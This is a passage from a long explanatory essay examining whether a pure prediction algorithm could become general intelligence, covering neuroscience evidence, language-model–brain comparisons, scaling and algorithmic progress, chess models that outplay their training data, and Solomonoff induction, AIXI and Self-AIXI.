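Some of the evidence comes from young songbirds, which memorise an older bird's song and practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the memorised song. When a bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the structure the flies learn with. These findings fit the idea of many specialised training signals, but Asterisk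 describes the theory's details as far from validated.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) adds evidence from maps of the cells in mouse brains. The cortex and other learning regions contain enormous numbers of neurons but largely repeat the same types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many highly specialised types. Chen and Macosko compare the learning regions to a neural network that grows by adding more of the same units, and the hypothalamus and brainstem to a complicated reward function. The number of cell types alone does not show what the cells compute, since swallowing and breathing also need specialised circuits. More direct evidence comes from stimulation experiments they cite, in which activating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itching, nausea or the experience of social isolation.

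In one respect, this account fits Karnofsky's view better than Friston's account does. If a predictive model of the world is separate from the drives that direct it, engineers could copy the model and let a user supply the goals. But the learning subsystem also proposes plans and judges them, which the 2011 program cannot do. The drives also affect what people learn, by making them explore and pay attention to faces and speech. A program with a fixed dataset can do without such drives only if whoever chose the data has already selected what it needs to learn from.

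### Sutskever's man without emotions

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had left him without emotions. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions work something like a value function, the V in the formula above. A chess player who loses a piece knows before the game ends that something has gone wrong, and emotions may give people similar early feedback on their decisions.

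If the man could still predict the results of his choices, he was in much the same position as the 2011 program, which can describe what each pair of socks would lead to but cannot prefer one. But Sutskever mentioned no test of the man's predictions. He was telling the story from memory and was unsure whether a stroke or an accident had caused the damage. The damage may have affected reasoning as well as emotion, and may not have removed emotion completely. So the case is a useful illustration, but it is weak evidence that emotion and prediction are separate systems.

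When Patel asked whether a language model might acquire something similar just from learning to predict text, Sutskever said that it could, but that this was not obvious. He also thought a value function would let AI systems learn faster, but that they could eventually learn the same things without one. Patel found it impressive that emotions are so useful while being fairly simple, and Sutskever broadly agreed. But shame, envy and grief often depend on detailed knowledge of other people. On Byrnes's account, too, a sophisticated learned model has to determine when the simple inborn signals fire.

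### Comparing language models with brains

Researchers can use language models to test the premise because they know the models learned to predict the next word. In a typical experiment, researchers give people and a model the same text. They record the people's brain activity and the model's internal activity, fit a formula that predicts one from the other, and test it on data they held back. If models that predict the next word better also match the brain better, perhaps the brain is predicting the next word too.

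In the most cited of these studies, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. The best model was GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI language model, which accounted for all the variation in one set except the noise that no model could predict. Models that predicted words better also tended to match the brain better. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues got good matches from models trained on about as many words as a child hears, and the better word predictors again matched better. In *Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor*, Carina Kauf and colleagues altered the sentences. Changes that made the text harder for the model to predict also made the match worse, but the match depended mostly on the meanings of words and much less on grammar.

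*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022) tested whether people predict each word of a story before they hear it. People were good at guessing the next word, and with enough context their guesses matched GPT-2's. The paper also reported signs of the next word in listeners' brain activity before they heard it. But *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (2026) offers another explanation for these signs, which is that neighbouring words in natural speech depend on each other. "Peanut" often comes before "butter", so the brain's response to "peanut" carries information about "butter" whether or not the listener is predicting anything.

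The comparisons between models have a similar problem. To predict words well, a model has to learn to identify parts of speech, topics and the nouns that pronouns refer to. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* points out that engineers can reuse what such models have learned for summarising, answering questions and many other tasks. Any system that understands language would need these features. A model may therefore match the brain because both have learned them, even if the brain learned them by some means other than prediction.

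*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious problem in a reanalysis of the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. The recordings came from ten people reading short passages, five reading single sentences and five listening to stories. The earlier study had divided the data at random, so sentences from the same passage could end up in both the fitting and the testing data. Brain activity changes slowly, so neighbouring sentences get similar responses partly because they are close in time. Hadidi and colleagues built a model that contained information only about which items were near each other, and none about language. It did about as well as GPT2-XL or better on all three sets.

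They then held back whole passages or stories for testing. The match for the model without language dropped to zero, while GPT2-XL's fell but stayed above zero. Among the 34 models that take context into account, better next-word prediction no longer went with a significantly better match. Models that read the words on both sides of a gap did about as well as models that only read forward, which would be unexpected if the match depended on forward prediction. In each set, more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained could be accounted for by word position, word rate and, for one of the sets, a simple table of word meanings.

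Hadidi and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to the whole field. Studies with more data and longer stories often find that better word predictors match the brain better, although the results are mixed. Older evidence that does not depend on these comparisons comes from the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. According to the 2026 review *Linguistics and human brain*, the N400 varies with how surprising the word is. *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* notes that language models' estimates of surprise fit many of these responses but are too high for some kinds of sentence and too low for others. So expectations probably influence how people understand language. But people also use their intelligence to solve problems and make plans, which none of these experiments tested.

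### What a system learned to do and how it thinks

In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that people who dismiss language models as "just" predictors of the next token (a word or piece of a word) confuse how a mind came about with how it works. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone working on a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Alexander also holds that the brain learned largely by predicting its next sensation, just as language models learn by predicting the next token. A child learns addition partly because it is the only reliable way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". But an adult doing a sum follows steps such as carrying the one, and doesn't feel as though they are predicting anything.

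His example from AI is a study of how Anthropic's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude tracks the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in a six-dimensional space, rather than just looking up how often a line break follows the last word. It compares this count with the length of the line by rotating the curve. Nobody designed this way of counting, which Claude learned through training on prediction.

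The distinction is sound, and it refutes the argument that a system cannot reason because it "only predicts". The parallel with people is weaker. Alexander calls predictive coding the most powerful of the brain's learning algorithms, but the brain also learns from reward, and his example doesn't separate prediction from reward, since a child who gives the right answer usually gets praise. The line-break study shows that learning to predict can produce a real calculation, but counting characters is much simpler than inventing a drug.

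The distinction also makes Karnofsky's premise harder to interpret. The "algorithm" that people implement could be the rule by which a baby's brain learns, or the methods of reasoning an adult has acquired through decades of using that rule. Someone who copied only the learning rule would have a machine that still had everything to learn. To copy the adult's methods, they would need to know what those methods are, and "prediction" may describe them no better than "reproduction" does.

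## The same algorithm on better hardware with more data

The second premise is that a copy of the human prediction algorithm, run on better hardware with more data, would predict at least as well as people in every domain. In the emails he and Tallinn published, Karnofsky expected far more, picturing a computer orders of magnitude more intelligent than people in every way. "Better hardware" and "more data" cover three separate gains. The computer could run the algorithm faster, run a larger version of it, or give it more experience than anyone gathers in a lifetime. How much each gain improves a prediction depends on what limits that prediction's accuracy.

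### Speed, scale and data

Faster hardware lets the same algorithm reach the same answers sooner. If a computer runs it a thousand times as fast as a brain, a problem that takes a person a month of thought, or about 160 working hours, takes the computer just under ten minutes. That can matter a great deal when an answer is needed by a certain time, as with a weather forecast. But only the thinking gets faster, so a project that needs a month of thought and eleven months of waiting for a clinical trial still takes about eleven months.

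A problem that needs a method nobody has is different. Suppose a researcher has a one in 1,200 chance of finding the method in any given month, so that finding it would take a century on average. The fast copy does a thousand months of thinking in one month, which gives it a 57% chance of finding the method. This assumes that each month is a fresh attempt, but someone who is stuck often stays stuck for the same reason. If the method depends on an observation that nobody has made, the chance is zero at any speed. Ancient astronomers who thought a thousand times faster would still have had no telescopes. Mathematics doesn't depend on new observations, which may be one reason AI systems have recently proved conjectures that people could not.

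Scale means a larger version of the same algorithm, such as a brain with more neurons or a neural network with more adjustable numbers. Nobody has enlarged a human brain to see what happens, although Chen and Macosko's comparison of its learning regions to a network that grows by adding more of the same units suggests that it might work. For language models there are measurements. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability, and related each model's score to the computation used to train it:

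C = k × ln F + b

Here C is the model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b reflects the quality of the training recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models and found an average of 0.168. The models within a generation share their algorithms and data, so k comes close to measuring the effect of scale alone.

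A thousandfold increase in computation would therefore add 0.168 × 6.9, or about 1.16 units. That would be a large gain, slightly more than the 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the next 1.16 units would take another thousandfold increase. The estimate is rough because k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 between generations, and a thousandfold increase is much larger than the differences in computation within any generation. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), but companies divide it among many models and their users.

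More data helps when the problem is a lack of experience. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous side effect in one patient in 50,000. A doctor who prescribes it to 20,000 people has only a one-in-three chance of seeing a case, and thinking harder about the other patients won't reveal the side effect. A program with the records of 100 million patients who took the drug would have about 2,000 cases. But more records wouldn't help if nobody wrote the side effect down.

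### Whether the human algorithm can be improved

More speed, scale and data don't change the algorithm itself. Karnofsky thought the algorithm might have to stay the same, because no computer could repeat evolution's millions of years of trial and error.

Tallinn gave four replies on 21 June 2011.

- Human thinking is very recent by evolution's standards, so evolution has probably not perfected it.
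- Evolution worked under severe constraints. It had to build a computer out of unsuitable materials that also had to do many jobs unrelated to thinking.
- Evolution selected for the survival of genes, not for good reasoning, and people's many cognitive biases reflect this.
- The first AGI would probably find easy improvements just because its mind was not human. It might, for example, be able to follow extremely long chains of inference.

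Karnofsky answered the same day. He thought people could address the last two points themselves by working out the human algorithm and running it in pure form. He accepted the other two as valid but did not know whether they outweighed evolution's head start. He thought an AGI might well find a better way to predict, but might just as easily fail, or succeed only with great effort.

The premise holds either way, because it only requires the program to match people. The dispute is about how far the program could then surpass them. Karnofsky's answer on biases is also weaker than it looks, because some biases may be useful shortcuts for a mind with little time and data, and nobody can remove the "distractions" from an algorithm without knowing which parts they are.

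Neither man had measurements of the contribution that better algorithms could make. Ho and colleagues now estimate that, for AI, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six every year. Matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later. The capability of the leading models has risen by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms would have produced about 0.3 of that even with no extra computation. On these figures, slightly more than half of the progress came from algorithms and the rest from hardware. But the estimates are very uncertain. The sixfold figure could be anything from 1 to 50, and the 0.3 anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Their measure of algorithmic progress also includes the choice of training data, so some of that progress comes from better data.

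A year later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave algorithms a larger role, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that they had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable anywhere at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The effects of algorithms and computing power are hard to separate, because researchers need a lot of computing power to find out which new algorithms work.

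These figures are about capability in general, and some of the algorithmic progress did not improve prediction. Kaplan compared models' scores on an index of capabilities with their loss, the average penalty for predicting the next token. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. The difference in scores came mainly from reinforcement learning, which the 2011 program does not include. But prediction has also improved. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the company's latest models.

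Some evidence also supports Tallinn's last reply. The evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI systems doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. These systems work alongside people and can test their ideas in experiments, so they do have a form of trial and error. A researcher can test a change to a small model in days, whereas testing a change to the brain through evolution took a generation.

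This weakens but does not refute Karnofsky's argument about evolution's head start. Engineers have quickly improved their own algorithm, but that may have been easy because it started out so much worse than the human one. It is probably still worse at using data.

### Predictors and imitators

Much of the data for any such program would come from people, as text they wrote or records of what they did. One worry is that a system that learns to predict people can only become as good as they are. If so, with more data the program might come to know every field as well as an ordinary expert without ever surpassing the best ones.

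Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that there is no such limit, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The author only had to multiply 83 by 97 and write down 8,051. A system that predicts the page from left to right gets 8,051 first and has to work out the two primes. With numbers this small, it could try each prime in turn and succeed on the twenty-third. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, a computer could still multiply them easily, but no known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a practical amount of time.

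Hashes are another example. A hash function turns text into a short code and is designed to be easy to run forwards but practically impossible to reverse. If a page gives the code before the text, only a system that could break the function would predict the text reliably. Yudkowsky's more important example was the results section of a scientific paper. The researchers report what happened in their experiment, but a system that has read only the method has to know what nature will do to predict the results.

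Even people's mistakes are harder to predict than to make. A person can misremember a date without effort, but predicting which wrong date they will give requires knowing them very well. Yudkowsky concluded that a predictor can need more intelligence than the writer it predicts, and that the task language models are trained on is harder than being a human.

According to one published reply, prediction indeed has no ceiling at human level, but the comparison is wrong because people can't reach a perfect score either. Brains predict their sensations, among other things, and for a physicist at a particle collider those sensations include the detector readings. Predicting those readings perfectly would be about as hard as predicting all the text on the internet. We therefore can't infer much from this difficulty about what a system with limited resources will learn. People who try to predict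 lottery numbers, for example, don't get better at it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrated this with a version of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's encrypted move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a system that trains on the game and wins a third of the time has not learned to play better than chance.

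Training to minimize log loss might not teach a system to make the hardest predictions, because they can have little effect on the average loss. Suppose one text in a million contains a list of products of large primes, and being able to factor them would reduce the loss on that text by 100. Averaged over all texts, the gain would be 0.0001. A system with limited capacity would do better using that capacity to learn grammar or common facts, which reduce the loss a little on almost every text.

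Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the claim that a system trained to imitate text cannot become smarter than the text. Both sides agree that this claim is false, and the hash example is enough to refute it. They disagree about whether the argument has any bearing on the systems that people actually train. The argument does not show that those systems will pass human level, or when.

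Christiano also asked where a model's useful thinking comes from. A researcher can ask a model directly how a news story will end, or ask it to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from following steps that people worked out first. Christiano expected AI to transform the world long before models became too good to benefit from such steps, so he considered the source of their ability an experimental question.

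### Predicting someone wiser than anyone

When Patel suggested in a 2023 interview that next-token prediction might only ever match people, Sutskever gave a different argument for why it could surpass them. He suggested asking a sufficiently good model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but the model might be able to extrapolate from ordinary people. To predict people's words well, it would have to understand what produces those words, including thoughts, feelings and ideas. It could then combine these to predict what someone who had never existed would do. Sutskever thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

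Predicting the advice of an imaginary wise person goes further than the earlier example of the doctor who asks what a specialist would reply, where the prediction could be no better than the specialist's advice. But it is hard to train a model to do this, because training corrects a model only when its prediction differs from what happened, and an imaginary person never writes anything to compare the prediction with. Since either would fit the text of ordinary people, the model might have learned what makes advice good, or only that wise people write calmly and quote the Stoics.

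The argument is more convincing where the data covers many levels of skill. A model that has learned how strong players differ from weak ones might extend that pattern to higher levels of skill. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examined Maia-3, a chess model that imitates human players at an adjustable level. At higher settings, the same network relied more on its deeper layers, much as stronger human players plan further ahead. So the model seems to have learned something about skill itself, beyond copying stronger players' favourite openings. Whether it could surpass the best players it learned from is a separate question, which an earlier experiment tested with much weaker players.

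### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on games from the chess website Lichess, which had about a billion games from the first ten months of 2023. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. It learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then had each model play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

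The models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating.

Only models run at low temperatures outplayed their teachers. Temperature is a setting that determines how closely a model's choices follow the probabilities it gives to each possible next move. At a temperature of 1, the model plays a move with a probability of 30% 30% of the time. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

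Suppose three players face the same position. Each finds the good move half the time and otherwise makes a mistake that the other two never make. A model that predicts them perfectly gives the good move a probability of 50% and each mistake about 17%. At a temperature of 1 it plays as well as they do, but at a temperature near 0 it always plays the good move, as though the players had voted. If all three instead make the same mistake 60% of the time, the model at a temperature near 0 always makes that mistake and plays worse than any of them.

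Zhang and colleagues proved that the model can't outperform the best player without lowering the temperature, at least when all the players face the same positions and contribute equally to the data. At a temperature of 1, the model's average result is the average of the players' results, which cannot be higher than the best player's. They also found that the gain was concentrated in a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Presumably these were positions where weak players tend to blunder.

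Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of variety. In common positions, the games with the higher rating limit contained a narrower range of moves. Averaging can remove the random mistakes that may separate a 1000-rated player from a 1500-rated one, but it can't supply the knowledge that a 1500-rated player needs to reach 2000. They also write that the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

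Lowering the 2011 program's temperature improves its play but makes its predictions worse, since people don't always choose the most popular move. The stronger player is the same prediction function with an added rule for choosing actions.

Later work found other ways for a model to outperform its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, 2025) invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, and had simulated experts write about it. In one experiment, each expert had 20% of the facts right and made random errors about the rest. A model trained on the writings of 100 of these experts got more than 80% right at low temperature.

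Real people often share misconceptions, so Abreu and colleagues also tested experts who knew different subjects. The model could do well even when each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts, but it needed many experts who wrote mostly about what they knew. If people write as much about subjects they misunderstand, the training data gives the model no way to separate the reliable sources from the unreliable ones. A model can also combine facts that no single source contained. One expert may know where a woman was born and another which river runs through that town, and a model trained on both may be able to name the river in her birthplace. Abreu and colleagues expect this to work when learning the facts and how to combine them is simpler than memorising every combination.

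Combining facts is closer to discovery than averaging out mistakes is. Much of science consists of connecting results from fields whose experts don't read each other's work. A program with a very large dataset would be well placed to do this, but only with facts that someone has already written down.

Training on stronger players also helps. CHSM8, a chess model from October 2026, likewise learned only to predict moves. It won 163 of 200 games against a model from the 2024 study and lost 7, a difference of about 363 rating points (*CHSM8*, 2026). A large gap was expected, because the older model was trained only on players rated up to 1500.

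### How much experience people and machines need

These chess models needed far more games than people do. Even if one of them was trained on only 1% of the billion games, a person playing ten a day would need about 2,700 years to play that many. Many people reach a rating of 1500 after a few thousand games. People can see the board and know the rules, but that explains at most part of the difference.

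Language shows a similar gap. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million in twenty years. Large language models train on trillions of words, at least ten thousand times as many. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models also learn about far more subjects than any one person, but a child learns to speak fluently from a small part of those 220 million words. According to the subtitle of Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, teenagers learn to drive 10,000 times faster than Waymo's robotaxi software.

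A teenager learning to drive, however, has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and other people move. Evolution also shaped the human brain, so some of the experience that people seem to do without is experience their ancestors had. An engineer who copied only the brain's learning rule might have to use data to replace what evolution provided.

Inefficiency with data hardly matters in chess or ordinary conversation, where there is more data than anyone could use, but it matters a great deal for a new disease with only forty case reports. A larger dataset about other diseases will help, but it won't add reports of the new one, and a program that needs ten thousand examples to learn what a doctor learns from forty could predict worse than the doctor however fast it runs.

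## The ideal predictor and what it needs in order to act

Real predictors fall short because they have too little computing power or use their data badly. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a method of prediction that has neither problem. No computer can run it, but it is a good test of Karnofsky's argument, because if even this predictor needs additions before it can pursue a goal, any prediction function people could build will need them too.

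### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data, which is written as a string of 0s and 1s.

1. List every program that a computer could run.
2. Give each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, much as Legg and Hutter weight environments. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024.
3. Discard every program whose output doesn't begin with the data.
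4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print a 1 next, and divide by the weight of all those that print another digit. The result is the probability of a 1.

The total weight of the programs that reproduce the data *x* is:

M(x) = Σ_{p prints x…} 2^(−length(p))

The probability that the next digit is 1 is then M(x1) / M(x), with the weights rescaled so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one. Suppose the data are 0101010 and only two programs remain. One has 10 bits and prints 01 over and over. The other has 15 bits and prints the same seven digits followed by endless zeros. The shorter program has 32 times the weight, so the probability of a 1 is 32/33, or about 0.97. If the next digit is 0 instead, the shorter program drops out. In reality infinitely many programs would remain, most of them with tiny weights.

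Hutter connects the method with Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the observations and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest.

The method learns fast, and there is a limit on how wrong it can be in total. Suppose the data come from a source μ, and the shortest program that describes μ has K(μ) bits. That program is one of those in the sum, so M gives any data at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that the true source gives them. (This ignores a small constant that depends on the programming language.) Taking logarithms, M's total log loss can exceed the true source's by at most K(μ) × ln 2, however long the data go on. The expected squared error of each prediction is at most half of its expected extra log loss, so:

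total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 / 2

For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, about as much as 125 characters of plain text, the limit on total squared error over all the method's predictions is 1,000 × 0.693 / 2, or about 347. Error here means the difference between the method's probability and the source's true probability. Being off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the method could be that far off about 34,700 times if it were exactly right every other time. With a fair coin, the method learns to give heads a probability of 0.5, but it still can't predict how each toss will land.

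*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) concludes that sequence prediction has a universally optimal solution. But the limit on that predictor's total expected squared error, measured against the true probabilities, rises with the complexity of the source. It is about 2.8 billion for a source that takes a gigabyte to describe. Earlier data on related subjects can lower the limit a great deal, because the description then has to cover only what is new about the source.

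The method is impossible to carry out because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all. A computer could run every program for a million steps and add up the weights of those that had matched the data by then. But a very short program that had printed nothing might produce a match on the next step and outweigh all the others. Running the programs for longer brings the sum closer to the right value, but nobody can know how close it is.

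### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

A computable method might still come close to the ideal predictor. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves that powerful computable predictors exist, but that all of them are complex. These predictors are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each next digit, with unlimited time and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

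Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a million random digits and continues with zeros. But for any predictor, there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. One can produce it by running the predictor and making each digit the opposite of what it guesses after seeing the previous digits.

A program can generate this sequence using only the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A 1,000-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of little more than 1,000 bits. So a predictor able to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits must itself have a complexity of at least about *n* bits. Guessing with probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because the sequence can always continue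 with the digit to which the predictor assigns a lower probability.

Legg also proves that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits and copies one that matches the data. To wait for the right number of programs, the predictor must contain a count of those that keep printing forever. This count is short enough to fit, but there is no general way to calculate it, so the proof shows that the predictor exists but not how to write it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits what mathematicians can prove about predictors beyond a moderate complexity.

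Karnofsky pictured the prediction function as a mathematical formula, and Legg's theorem rules out a short formula that could learn everything a complex world might contain. The theorem is much less of an obstacle to predicting as well as people do, because people would also fail on a sequence designed to defeat them. Such a sequence does the opposite of whatever is forecast. Most natural processes don't behave that way, although a rival in business or war might.

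The 2011 program also has a large fixed dataset, which counts towards its complexity. A short learning rule with a gigabyte of data built in can be a very complex predictor, so the theorem allows the rule itself to be simple. But complexity alone is not enough for good prediction, since a gigabyte of random digits would add complexity without adding skill.

### AIXI: the predictor with four additions

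Even with a perfect prediction for every action, Solomonoff's predictor would do nothing. Hutter's AIXI turns it into an agent with four additions:

- a set of actions to choose from
- a reward with each observation
- a horizon, the number of turns over which rewards count
- a procedure that alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over what might happen next

At the start of its life, AIXI chooses the first action as follows:

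a₁ = argmax_{a₁} Σ_{e₁} max_{a₂} Σ_{e₂} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r₁ + … + r_m) × ξ(e₁…e_m | a₁…a_m)

Each *a* is an action, and each *e* is what the agent perceives afterwards, including the reward *r*. "Argmax" means the action with the highest total, and *m* is the last turn that counts. The symbol ξ stands for Solomonoff's predictor, changed so that each program also receives the agent's actions as input. On later turns, AIXI repeats the calculation with everything that has happened so far added to the data.

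| Part of the formula | What it does | Is it prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| ξ | Gives the probability of each possible future, given the actions | Yes |
| a₁ … a_m | Lists what the agent can do | No |
| r₁ + … + r_m | Determines which futures are good | No, although ξ predicts the rewards |
| m | Determines how far ahead rewards count | No |
| max and Σ in turn | Chooses the best action at each turn and averages over what may follow | No, although the averages use ξ's probabilities |

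The planning loop contains simple versions of most of these additions, since it tries every action and scores the outcomes. In the two-line program, the user has to supply them all.

Suppose an agent chooses where to have lunch on each of two days. The familiar café always gives a reward of 0.4. The new café either always gives 1 or always gives 0. An 11-bit program describes the good version and a 10-bit program describes the bad one, so the bad version has twice the weight, and the probability that the new café is good is 1/3. AIXI works backwards from the second day.

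1. After a good lunch at the new café, going back is worth 1 and the familiar café 0.4, so the agent goes back.
2. After a bad lunch there, going back is worth 0 and the familiar café 0.4, so it chooses the familiar one.
3. After a first day at the familiar café, it has learned nothing. The new café is worth 0.33 and the familiar one 0.4, so it stays with the familiar one.
4. On the first day, the new café is worth 1/3 × (1 + 1) + 2/3 × (0 + 0.4), or 0.93 over the two days. The familiar café is worth 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.80. The agent tries the new café.

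With a horizon of one day, the same predictions favor the familiar café instead, since 0.4 is more than 0.33. The alternation also matters, because an agent that had to fix both lunches in advance could get at most 0.80, by going to the familiar café twice. It gets 0.93 only by seeing how the first lunch turns out before choosing the second. The planning loop would match this only if its list of actions included conditional plans, such as "try the new café, and go back if it's good".

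Before introducing rewards, Hutter describes the agent and its environment as two programs that exchange messages, and notes that they are symmetric. Only the reward determines which of the two has a goal. Hutter also points out that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play perfect chess but not to drive a car, because the task of driving is hard to define.

Like the predictor inside it, AIXI is impossible to run. Hutter therefore constructed a computable version, AIXItl, and proved it superior to any other agent whose program has at most *l* bits and takes at most *t* steps per turn. But AIXItl itself needs about t × 2^l steps per turn, and if *l* is only 1,000, 2^l is a number with 302 digits.

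### An agent that predicts its own actions

In AIXI, the search through possible futures is separate from prediction. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces much of this search with predictions of its own behaviour. It has one predictor for its environment and another for its own behaviour. The second is a weighted mixture of many policies, and a policy gains weight when it gives high probability to the actions the agent actually took.

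For each action it could take now, Self-AIXI estimates the total reward it would get if it took that action and then behaved as it predicts it would. It takes the action with the highest estimate. It uses a predictor of its own behaviour to supply the later actions instead of searching for the best ones.

In the café example, suppose Self-AIXI expects to choose at random on the second day, whatever happened on the first. It then values starting at the new café at 0.70 and starting at the familiar one at 0.77, so it wrongly picks the familiar one. But on the second day it picks the better café, since only one choice remains. If it faces many such pairs of days, it can learn from its own record that it chooses well on second days, which raises its estimate for starting at the new café towards 0.93. In this way, improvements in its last choices can lead to better earlier ones without a search.

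Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time. They also compared practical approximations of the two in five environments, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two. They thought the approach would suit large language models, which are already strong predictors.

### What the proof assumed

The proof assumes that the mixture of policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy. This is difficult to arrange for the same reason that Legg's predictors fail. An agent that could calculate exactly what it was about to do could do the opposite. Catt and colleagues gave no example of a set of policies that met the condition.

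Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, constructed one using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably print, even programs that use the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. A computer can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, but it cannot calculate how close it has come.

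The other, more troublesome assumption is roughly that Self-AIXI's shortfall after an action it hasn't been taking is not much larger than its shortfall after the actions it normally takes. Catt and colleagues expected this to hold except in unusual cases, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that nobody had shown it for any set of environments and policies. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), Wyeth complains that the assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion". Wyeth and colleagues also found that one of the original formulas wrongly fails to update on the agent's latest action.

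Wyeth illustrates the problem with an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.7 and drowning 0. If the agent gives itself a 60% chance of deciding to swim, jumping in is worth 0.6, so it stays on shore. It would swim every time if it jumped in, but it never jumps, so it never learns this. An agent that plans as AIXI does would assume it would swim.

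The limit on Solomonoff induction's prediction errors doesn't help here, because it applies to predictions of what actually happens, and the agent never sees what follows a jump. Wyeth proposed replacing the assumption with a more transparent one, that the agent sufficiently trusts itself, but later marked the resulting theorem as broken.

### Making the agent explore

Kim and Lee repaired the proof by changing the agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). Their version of Self-AIXI usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. Every sequence of actions therefore has some chance of occurring, so predictions about untried actions cannot stay badly wrong forever. Kim and Lee proved, without the second assumption, that this agent eventually comes within a small margin ε of the best possible performance.

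The guarantee includes no deadline. If the agent has ten actions and acts randomly once in a thousand turns, a particular sequence of three actions that it would never choose deliberately comes up about once in a trillion attempts. A small margin always remains because the random actions never stop.

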